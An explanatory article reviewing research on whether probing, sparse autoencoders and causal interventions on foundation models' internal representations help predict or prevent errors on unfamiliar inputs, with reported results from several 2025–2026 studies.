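# Does understanding a foundation model's internal representations make it more reliable on unfamiliar inputs?

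## The question and how it can be tested

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and many of the models that sort or describe photographs. These models are often less accurate on inputs unlike their training and test data. Interpretability researchers study what a model computes between its input and its output, and some expect that knowing what it represents internally would let them foresee these failures, catch them as they happen or prevent them. Experiments can test that expectation, but interpreting the results requires knowing what researchers measure inside a model and what they compare it with.

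### What researchers examine inside a model

Suppose a company trains an image classifier to recognise cows, using photographs from farms. Nearly every cow stands on grass, and nearly every photograph without a cow shows a road, a barn or a room. The classifier can reach high accuracy by responding to the grass. If it does, it will still score well on new photographs from the same farms, but it will label a cow on a beach "no cow" and an empty meadow "cow". Grass is a spurious cue here, meaning a property that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere.

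The classifier turns a photograph into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called the photograph's activation at that layer. An internal representation is the pattern in activations that carries a particular piece of information. For example, if the activations at the tenth layer move in the same direction whenever a photograph contains grass, that direction is the tenth layer's representation of grass. Single numbers in the list (neurons) seldom correspond to single concepts. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, starts from a common hypothesis about why. The hypothesis is that a model stores concepts as directions, and fits in more concepts than the activation has numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles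 to one another.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To test whether the cow classifier represents grass, the researcher labels a few hundred photographs "grass" or "no grass", runs them through the classifier and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. The researcher adjusts the probe's weights, leaving the cow classifier unchanged, until the sum is high for grass and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new photographs, that layer contains information about grass, but the classifier's answer may not depend on it.

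With a probe, the researcher has to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. For an activation x, the SAE that Templeton and colleagues used computes

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

where each dᵢ is a learned direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of entry i, itself a weighted sum of the numbers in x with negative results set to zero. Training minimises the average of

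‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + fₙ(x)‖dₙ‖).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using many dictionary entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry is called a feature. Researchers usually label a feature with a human concept after looking at the inputs that activate it most, so an SAE for the cow classifier might have one feature labelled "grass" and another "horns". The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on average for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

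Probes and SAEs describe activations. An intervention changes them while the model runs, so the researcher can see how the output changes. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component or a direction, often by replacing an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). If the score for "cow" falls when a researcher ablates the grass direction while the classifier processes a photograph of a meadow, that is evidence that the classifier uses grass. A researcher can also copy a representation from one input to another. For example, they can put the grass representation from the meadow into the model's run on a photograph of a cow on a beach. If the answer changes to "cow", grass is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that the model computes and that affects its output. Interchange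 intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often such swaps change the output as a hypothesis predicts. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way.

### What is out of distribution?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a system and the data it later runs on. If P(x, y) is how often input x occurs with correct answer y in the fitting data, and Q(x, y) is how often it does in the later data, shift means that P and Q differ. Inputs typical of P are in-distribution, and inputs that P would almost never produce are out-of-distribution. Both terms depend on which system's fitting data P describes, and an interpretability experiment usually involves several systems.

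An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. For example, a model trained on photos of cows in pastures may give a wrong answer when shown a cow on a beach.

A probe has its own training set, usually far smaller than the model's. Suppose the farm photographs covered all seasons but the researcher trained the grass probe only on summer pictures. A frosty pasture is then familiar to the classifier but not to the probe, which may output "no grass" even though the classifier's representation of grass is intact. The same problem can arise with SAEs. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs only on text, and left out the chat format in which people use Claude, although the model handles both images and chats.

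An explanation is a claim about what a representation means or does, such as "this direction represents grass and raises the score for cow". The claim is out of distribution on inputs unlike those a researcher used to check it. For example, the direction might track any green surface, in which case the explanation would seem right on farm photographs but be wrong for a picture of a billiard table. An explanation can also fail while the probe stays accurate. On snowy photographs, the probe may still detect grass even though the classifier's answer now depends on something else.

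People easily confuse the reliability of a probe with the reliability of the language model whose activations it reads. When a probe stays accurate on a new kind of text, this shows that the probe generalises. It doesn't show that the model has become more reliable, because the model may have handled that text well all along.

### The case for expecting help

A classifier that correctly labels cows in a pasture, on a beach, in snow and in a lorry must compute something about the animal, because the scenes have little else in common. Likewise, on other tasks, a model that gives right answers under varied conditions has to compute the intermediate quantities on which those answers depend. If researchers can find those quantities, they can check whether a model computes them and on which inputs the computation goes wrong, perhaps before anyone has collected examples of the failure.

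Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) while one relies on sound computation and the other on brittle shortcuts, so test accuracy cannot distinguish them. They propose using interpretability to evaluate models, which would help people repair known faults, find faulty mechanisms behind outputs that look correct, and predict failures that have not yet appeared. For this to work, claims about a model's internals would have to be falsifiable (some test could prove them wrong), reproducible and predictive. Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods on these standards, including SAEs and probes, and none met all three.

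More specifically, Cirillo and colleagues hope that researchers might identify the activations that matter on out-of-distribution inputs. Researchers could then confine the model's computation to those activations, or reward the model during training for relying on them.

However, a classifier may compute the animal's shape and still base its answer on the grass, or it may use shape for some photographs and grass for others. So the right quantity must be present in the model's activations and also causally affect its answer on the inputs in question.

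Anthropic hopes that interpretability can serve as a kind of test set, which is data that developers hold back from training so that the score on it is an independent check. In a 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described interpretability as something like an "extended test set", an X-ray that could indicate what a model would do in situations that no one had tried, but said it was not "anywhere near up to the task yet". The following year, Templeton and colleagues wrote of a "test set for safety" that would show whether models that appear safe in training will be safe in use, provided the analysis holds off-distribution. Their reasons for optimism were that features learned from text also responded to images of the same things, and that features often responded to both abstract discussion of a concept and concrete instances of it.

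They called these observations very preliminary and warned against inferring much from them. They also wrote that their work had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many seemed plausibly so. Images were new to the SAE but not to Claude, which was built to accept them, so the observation about images leaves open how well an analysis would hold on inputs that are new to the model. The comparison with a test set is also imperfect, because an ordinary test set comes with right answers and so measures performance directly, while inspecting activations measures it through an explanation that someone must already have verified.

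### The case against

Researchers base an explanation of a model on a sample of inputs, so it can be wrong in the same ways as any other conclusion drawn from a sample. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a similar weakness, since probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They therefore want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against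 explicit alternatives.

A larger sample reduces some of these errors, but it doesn't solve the problem that Lee and colleagues illustrate with a translation. A model translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, where the noun needs a gender, and produces the masculine *el doctor*. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of them, so "doctor" and "male" describe its activity equally well. If it represents "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias; if it represents "male", the model merely expresses the person's gender. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor could distinguish these interpretations, but no sentence from the training distribution can. Grass and greenness can't be told apart in the farm photographs for the same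 reason.

A component's effect can also vary with the data. Cirillo and colleagues note that a component responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the components that cause a behaviour. They hope it will help under distribution shift, but the limitation they list for it is poor performance under those conditions.

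Explanations may still hold on new inputs, but evidence from familiar inputs cannot settle whether they do, so researchers have to check them on unfamiliar ones. However, a researcher who already has labelled photographs of cows on beaches can measure the classifier's accuracy on them directly. The explanation is worth the effort only if it adds something to that measurement, such as a warning about an unlabelled photograph or a correct prediction for a kind of shift that the check did not include.

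### Four uses and a common test

Researchers have looked for that extra benefit in four uses of a model's internals. The most direct is predicting failures by estimating whether the model's answer to a given input will be right, or which rule it will follow on new kinds of input. A related use is detecting a particular condition as it arises, such as a harmful request to a chatbot or a false statement in its reply. The third use, steering, alters the model's behaviour while it runs, as when a researcher subtracts the grass direction every time the cow classifier processes a photograph. The fourth is changing how the model is trained. For example, a developer could penalise the classifier during fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a model to a task) whenever its activations move along the grass direction.

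Using interpretability tools to change how a model is trained conflicts to some extent with the idea of a test set, which is kept out of training. Amodei warns in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on the outputs of these tools, because the tools would then no longer be an independent check. If a developer penalises a classifier for representing grass along a particular direction, the classifier may learn to carry the same information in another form, which a probe for the old direction would miss.

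Other methods can do each of these tasks without any knowledge of the representation. The probability that a classifier assigns to its own answer is often lower when the answer is wrong, so it can be used to predict errors. A second language model can read a conversation and flag harmful requests. A written instruction may change a chatbot's behaviour as effectively as a steering vector does, and ordinary fine-tuning with some beach photographs added may stop a classifier from relying on grass. The best such method for a given task is the baseline, and all four uses can be tested by comparison with it on shifted data. A common measure for predictors and detectors is the AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a method based on activations predicts the cow classifier's errors on beach photographs with an AUC of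 0.80, but the classifier's own confidence reaches 0.85, the method is unnecessary for that task.

The comparison is fair only if both methods get the same labelled data and are tuned with similar care. It should include results on familiar data too, because a steering vector that improves accuracy on the beach photographs may reduce it on the farm ones. It also matters whether the new data are out of distribution for the model, the probe or the explanation.

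Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved towards this way of judging its work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. They advise researchers to start with the simplest methods and to design new ones only once baselines have failed. A 2026 forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that interpretability has overheads that black-box methods do not, so the research that survives is whatever performed well enough, whether or not it produced understanding. That is a reasonable complaint about how a science sets its priorities. For the narrower question of whether models become more reliable, comparison with baselines is still the right test, although a method that does worse than a baseline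 may still rest on a correct explanation.

A method can outperform the alternatives without anyone understanding the model's representations. A linear probe, for example, can work as a black box. The researcher supplies labelled activations and an algorithm sets the weights, but nobody needs to know what the resulting direction means or whether the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues list probing and steering, along with prompting, among the simple methods to try first, while other researchers dispute whether linear probes count as interpretability. "White-box" monitoring inspects a model's activations directly, and how much anyone has to understand about them depends on the monitor's design. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this kind of monitoring a prominent place in the current work of Anthropic's interpretability team, which used to concentrate on a full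 account of how models work.

Showing that understanding caused a gain therefore requires a second comparison, with a probe trained on the same activations and labels but without any hypothesis about what the activations mean. In the cow example, the difference could be large. A researcher who has established that the classifier relies on grass can predict that it will find cows in empty meadows before seeing it make that mistake. The probe has to learn from examples of errors, and the classifier makes hardly any on the farm photographs.

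## Predicting a language model's errors from the variables it computes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a language model's mistakes without needing examples of them. They located the causal variables behind the model's correct answers to ordinary prompts, altered the prompts, and checked whether the model still computed those variables. They expected more wrong answers when it didn't. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

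One of their tasks is to decide whether a price falls within a range, such as whether an item that costs $8 costs between $5 and $10. A simple procedure is to check whether 5 is less than 8 (the lower check) and whether 8 is less than 10 (the upper check), and to answer "yes" if both are true. Earlier research had proposed that language models solve the task this way. This is a hypothesis about two causal variables, the results of the lower and upper checks, each of which is either true or false.

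### Locating a variable

Huang and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the two checks. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares DAS to debugging. A programmer runs a program on two inputs, pauses both runs at the same line, copies one variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the first run then produces the output that the copied value should lead to, the variable controls the output. A language model has no named variables, and the result of a check may be spread over many of the numbers in an activation, so DAS has to learn which directions in the activation encode it.

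The search starts from pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. In each pair, the base is the run to be changed, and the source is the run that supplies the new value. Suppose the question in the base is whether $3 is between $5 and $10. The lower-bound check is false and the upper-bound check is true, so the answer is "no". The source has the same question about $8, so both checks are true. Copying the result of the lower-bound check from the source into the base makes both of the base's checks true, so the hypothesis predicts that its answer will change to "yes", even though the base prompt still contains $3.

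To make the swap, the researcher picks a layer and a token, and takes the activations r_base and r_source there. The new activation is

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

where I is the identity matrix and the rows of Q are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. Multiplying by QᵀQ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along those directions, and multiplying by I − QᵀQ keeps the rest. For example, take activations of just two numbers and let Q contain the single direction (0.6, 0.8). If the base is (1, 2) and the source is (3, −1), their positions along that direction are 2.2 and 1.0. The swap moves the base to (0.28, 1.04), which has the source's position of 1.0 along the direction and is unchanged at right angles to it.

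The model then finishes its run from r_new. At first the directions are arbitrary and most swaps don't have the predicted effect. DAS adjusts Q, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the predicted answer after the swap. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs for this. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the search has succeeded. Over N pairs, with yᵢ the predicted answer and ŷᵢ the answer after the swap,

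IIA = (1/N) × (number of pairs for which ŷᵢ = yᵢ).

In the price task, the swaps worked best at the token holding the whole-number part of the item's price. The lower check was at about layers 8 to 10, and the upper check was at layers 11 and 12.

### From swaps to a prediction

The same kind of question can be asked in pounds, such as whether an item at £8 costs between £5 and £10. (Huang and colleagues call this a change to lira, whose sign looks the same as the pound's.) The arithmetic is the same as with dollars, but Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. The aim is to predict which answers are wrong.

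The first of their two methods, counterfactual simulation, makes the new prompt the source and uses k verified examples as bases. These are dollar prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. With k = 4, a test of the lower check might look like this:

| Verified example | Lower check | Upper check | Original answer | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3, between $5 and $10? | false | true | no | yes |
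| $7, between $9 and $12? | false | true | no | yes |
| $6, between $2 and $15? | true | true | yes | yes |
| $14, between $4 and $11? | true | false | no | no |

In each case the researcher copies the lower check from the £8 run into the dollar run. If Llama worked out that 8 is more than 5 in spite of the new currency, all four answers should match the last column, for a score of 4/4 = 1. If the £ sign upset the comparison and the activation encodes "false", the first two answers will stay at "no" and the third will probably change to "no", so the score drops to 1/4. In general,

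score = (1/k) × (number of verified examples whose answer after the swap matches the prediction).

A low score marks the answer as a likely error. The upper check is tested separately, at its own layers. The choice of examples matters for this test because Huang and colleagues saw signs that Llama answers "no" without making the upper check when the lower check is false.

Using several examples reduces the influence of everything else in the prompt. If V is the causal variable, Y the answer and B the background (the rest of the activation), each example supplies a different B, and averaging over them estimates

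P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)].

An answer that V supports against many backgrounds is one that the model probably reached in its usual way.

Comparing two numbers doesn't require a language model, so the price task is useful mainly because its mechanism is known. On other tasks, the method can work without an answer key. For example, if the model says that a city is in Japan, copying the located variable into prompts about other cities should make the model say "Japan" there too. A variant skips extracting an answer from the text and instead uses the probabilities of the first few output tokens.

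Their second method, value probing, needs no swaps once DAS has found the directions. They train a linear probe to predict the variable's value from those directions, using only prompts the model answered correctly. The score for a new prompt is the probability the probe assigns to the most likely value. For the £8 question, a probability of 0.98 for "true" predicts that the model will answer correctly. A probability of 0.55 means the activation lies near the boundary between "true" and "false", which suggests an error.

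### Ten altered prompts

Besides prices, Huang and colleagues used four tasks. In one, Llama reads a sentence about two people, one of whom is named twice, and has to give the other name. Another asks which country a city is in. The third is MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. In the last, Llama is instructed not to answer questions about Harry Potter and fails if it identifies a passage from the books. Each of the five tasks has two altered versions, making ten shifts. The altered prompts are out of distribution for the probes and the located variables, which came from ordinary prompts. They may still resemble Llama's training data, because Huang and colleagues defined the shifts by the task's mechanism, not by what the model had seen.

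One baseline is confidence, the probability Llama assigns to its own output. The other is a linear probe trained on activations at the last prompt token to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives AUCs for seven of the shifts. For confidence, it shows the best of four versions on each shift, which favours confidence because the best version can't be known in advance.

| Task and change | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
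|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: £ instead of $ | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
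| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had the best score on 8 of the 10 shifts, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On dollar prompts, the last-token probe did better, scoring 0.955 to counterfactual simulation's 0.907. The probe had evidently learned something that correlates with correct answers about dollars but not about pounds, much as the cow classifier had learned to rely on grass.

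Larger shifts hurt confidence more. In the city task, the prompt begins with two worked examples, and Huang and colleagues tried taking both from a single country. With Vietnamese examples Llama's accuracy was 89%, and confidence and counterfactual simulation were equally good at predicting errors (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the best version of confidence to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. (The paper's main results give those last two AUCs beside an accuracy of 78%, which is its figure for Panama in the country-by-country results.)

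At least part of the gain comes from knowing where to read the activations. Huang and colleagues also trained an ordinary correctness probe at the locations where DAS had found the causal variables. Over the six shifts in prices, names and cities, its AUC averages 0.81, against 0.70 for the same kind of probe at the last token. Both probes learned from right and wrong answers, so the difference comes from their location. A researcher without a hypothesis could try every layer and token and keep the location with the best accuracy, but accuracy on familiar prompts doesn't narrow the choice much, because many locations predicted correctness on those prompts. Only a few still did after the shift, and those were largely the ones where interventions changed the answer.

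This is good evidence that causal analysis can find signals that still work when prompts change. But on MMLU and the Harry Potter task, the causal variable was at the last prompt token anyway, so the analysis did not identify a better place to probe.

### Where the advantage shrinks

The size of the gain depends on how much researchers know about how the model does the task. They have a nearly complete account for the price and name tasks. For MMLU, they know only how a model picks out the position of the right option. That process is the same for questions about international law and abstract algebra, and it doesn't include how the model works out the answer to either. On MMLU prompts with a misleading option, the variables predicted errors slightly better than the model's confidence did (0.810 against 0.770), but on ordinary prompts they did worse (0.785 against 0.810).

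Even for prices, the result depends on how the method reads the output. The 0.856 comes from the version that extracts a "yes" or "no" from Llama's reply. The version based on the first output tokens scored 0.624, about the same as the baselines. Value probing scored 0.777, so the located directions carried useful information. But value probing was erratic elsewhere and scored only 0.611 on Chinese names.

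Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of computation, because it adds k runs of the model for every input and each run may have to generate many tokens. Huang and colleagues didn't apply it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because of the computation required. DAS requires someone to propose the variable first, and it assumes that the variable lies in a linear subspace, that is, along a fixed set of directions.

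*Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no hypothesis about each task. The method identifies the word that the model's later layers seem to promote most strongly, pushes the activations towards or away from it with increasing force, and records the smallest push that changes the meaning of the answer. Wrong answers tended to change with smaller pushes than right ones. Across three models and five sets of questions, the size of the push distinguished wrong answers from right ones with AUCs between 0.56 and 0.75. These were standard question sets, not prompts altered to cause errors, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on unfamiliar inputs.

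The ten shifts Huang and colleagues used were fairly mild. Llama still answered most of the altered questions correctly, and the prompts kept the task explicit. The researchers also removed replies they couldn't classify as right or wrong. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they may include some of the odder failures that a new kind of input can cause. Every method was tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. That doesn't affect the AUC, but when only 9% of answers are wrong, as with prices in pounds, even a good predictor will raise many false alarms.

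Locations with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relationship broke down as IIA approached 1. Some representations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it answers correctly. For instance, if Llama always reads the price correctly and errs only in the comparison, checking that it has read the price won't reveal the error.

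### An extension to computer code

In November 2026, Campos and colleagues applied both methods to a harder problem. They had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write programs and then say whether each program was correct. The models' accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect programs, ranged from 57% to 74% across the datasets, so it would be useful to know which verdicts to trust. The causal variable was the model's internal assessment of the program, and they used DAS to look for it in six dimensions of the activation.

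The researchers fitted each predictor on programs in Python, C++ or Java and tested it on the other two languages. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data. The AUCs for predicting whether a verdict was right were as follows:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
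| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The result for Qwen3-Coder looks like a modest version of the earlier one. In a new language, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. When the task was to predict whether the program itself was correct, rather than the model's verdict on it, the causal methods did no better than the best alternative for either model.

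All the methods did worse when the kind of programming task changed. When Campos and colleagues fitted the predictors on algorithmic puzzles and tested them on practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell below 0.5, while confidence scored 0.552. When the training and test tasks were swapped, the causal methods scored 0.680 and 0.695, well above the ordinary probe's 0.516, but confidence reached 0.669 without any training. A located variable may therefore help after a change of programming language but be useless after a larger change, which a test on new languages alone would not reveal.

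In the same study, value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen3-Coder, although simulation needed 16 extra runs per program. Replacing the located directions with random ones in the same number of dimensions lowered the AUC in a new language from 0.70–0.75 to 0.48–0.61. The gain therefore depended on the specific directions, and the small size of the subspace doesn't explain it. Most of the gain, however, came from recognising problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. All the trained methods scored about 0.62 when comparing two programs written for the same problem.

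On gpt-oss, the gap between causal control and prediction was much wider than in the earlier study. At layers 17 to 21 the IIA was between 0.91 and 0.95, so swapping the located directions nearly always changed the verdict as intended. Yet value probing at those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than with random directions. At two earlier layers, where the IIA was only 0.54 to 0.64, the learned directions predicted better than random ones. A subspace can evidently control a model's verdict without indicating whether the verdict is right, and a high IIA may not even show that the model normally uses the subspace. Researchers therefore can't use IIA to choose a layer and need held-out examples of right and wrong verdicts instead. This makes the method less appealing, because it was supposed to work without errors to learn from.

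### A public competition

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge tests a similar ability on difficult mathematics. AIMO stands for AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, announced the challenge in July. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model will also solve altered versions (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, 2026). The alterations include rewording, renamed variables, typing errors and irrelevant information. Some versions have no solution, and the model should say so. Making one problem unsolvable reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on it from 100% to 10%.

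Entrants may use activations, but they may also use token probabilities and other statistics that require no knowledge of a model's internals, so a winning entry won't necessarily be a success for interpretability. In the organisers' preliminary tests on one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last prompt token was right 58.4% of the time and a classifier based on confidence signals during the model's reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measured accuracies are uncertain by several percentage points.

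The organisers planned to publish the final ranking on 1 December 2026, but it does not appear to be public yet. The workshop is due on 11 December, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes one team's entry. The team noticed that whenever the organisers had labelled several models on the same problem, the labels agreed, so robustness seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model. Using 497 problems without robustness labels, they trained linear probes to estimate from a model's activations how long a reference model would reason about a problem. They then predicted that models would be robust on the easier problems.

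The method was right on 10 of 14 hidden validation cases in the small-model track and 14 of 21 in the main track. Always giving the same answer for each model got 9 and 12 right. A difference of one or two cases is very weak evidence. The team had also chosen its thresholds partly from class balances it had inferred from earlier submissions to the same hidden sets. The method did better on 34 labelled examples, getting 28 right, compared with 24 for a rule based on problem length, but the team had used those examples to decide that easier should mean more robust. On an older set of school competition problems, the relationship reversed and the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

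Ishraq and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in how the problems were altered. In the olympiad sample, the most common reason for a "not robust" label was that the model missed an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. In the older set, the reason was usually a change of subject matter, which the organisers had made more often to easy problems. The team also criticises the organisers' probe baseline of 58.4%, because the organisers picked the best layer after seeing the results. Choosing the layer on separate data gives 55.2%.

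The team had no evidence that the model uses the difficulty estimate, whereas DAS looks for variables that the model does use. When the team shifted one model's activations along the estimated direction at a middle layer, the probes' readings at later layers changed, but the length of the model's reasoning did not.

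## Predicting which rule a model will follow from its attention patterns

Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers and had to know which causal variables to look for. Another approach is to compare many models that do equally well on familiar data and look for an internal feature that indicates how each will behave on new data. Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained hundreds of small Transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on tasks where either of two rules fits the training data perfectly. They then used measurements of each model on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on inputs where the rules give different answers.

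### Counting or nesting

In the main task, a model classifies a string of brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to close an earlier opening one. One can check this by reading the string from left to right and keeping a running total, called the depth, that adds 1 for each "(" and subtracts 1 for each ")". In a properly nested string, the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

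| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | true | true | yes, labelled "true" |
| `((()` | false | false | yes, labelled "false" |
| `())(()` | true | false | no |

Each model trained on 200,000 different strings of up to 40 brackets. Both rules gave the same answer for every string, so the labels didn't indicate which rule was intended. The new, out-of-distribution strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule. The shortest example is `)(`. Li and colleagues scored "false" as correct, so a model that follows the nesting rule gets 100% and one that only counts brackets gets 0%.

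They trained 270 models, 90 each with one, two and three layers, and all of them were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, they behaved in three main ways. One group counted, including 66 models that scored exactly 0%. A second group came close to the nesting rule, including 28 models that scored at least 90%, though only three scored 100%. The third group, 18 single-layer models, answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. That rule would fail on familiar strings, so these models must have been doing something else there. Many of the remaining models fell between counting and nesting. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data could move a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

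### Looking for the rule in the attention weights

Transformers pass information between tokens through attention heads, and each layer has one or more of them. For a given token, a head computes a weight for that token and each earlier one. The weights a₁, …, aₙ are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where vⱼ is a list of numbers computed from token j. A token with a weight of 0.9 therefore dominates the output, and one with a weight near zero hardly affects it. The bracket models give their answer at a marker that ends the string, so Li and colleagues examined the weights there.

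Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention weights depend on where the depth is negative. They call a bracket at which this happens a violation. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. A violation-detecting head puts more weight on violations than on other brackets. A sign-matching head does so only if the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise favours the other brackets. They call a head hierarchical if it fits either description on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. The reasoning is that a model has to track depth to follow the nesting rule, whereas counting requires only the totals.

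No single-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those with at least one such head on familiar strings generalised as expected, meaning they classified more than half of the new strings as false. However, only 68% of the models that generalised this way had such a head.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on models they had set aside, comparing the hierarchical-head rule with two alternatives. One was a classifier that used general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, with no hypothesis about nesting. The other used only the training settings: the number of layers, the number of heads, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). The table gives AUCs for identifying models in the nesting group.

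| Predictor | Models set aside at random | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training data included models with the same settings, the settings alone gave better predictions than attention did. With an unfamiliar combination, the settings were almost useless, but attention still helped. The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both tests, so knowing about nesting did not improve accuracy. However, that knowledge made it possible to predict a model's rule without first training a classifier on models whose behaviour on new strings was already known.

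For these models, it would be much easier to enter `)(` and check the output. Li and colleagues knew what kind of head to look for because they knew both rules, and anyone who knows both rules can construct a string for which they give different answers.

### Turning statements into questions

The second task was to turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to front the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). In the training sentences, both rules moved the same word. They move different words in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

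Li and colleagues analysed 79 six-layer models that differed essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. All were perfect on familiar sentences. The researchers searched the first three layers of each model for an attention head that, just before the model produced the question, put more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 models. Its presence predicted use of the hierarchical rule with a precision of 0.76 (the share of models with the head that followed the rule) and a recall of 0.85 (the share of rule-following models that had the head).

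Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule, so predicting that rule for every model would be right about 67% of the time. Using the head raises this only to about 72%. On held-out models, the head's AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for general attention statistics.

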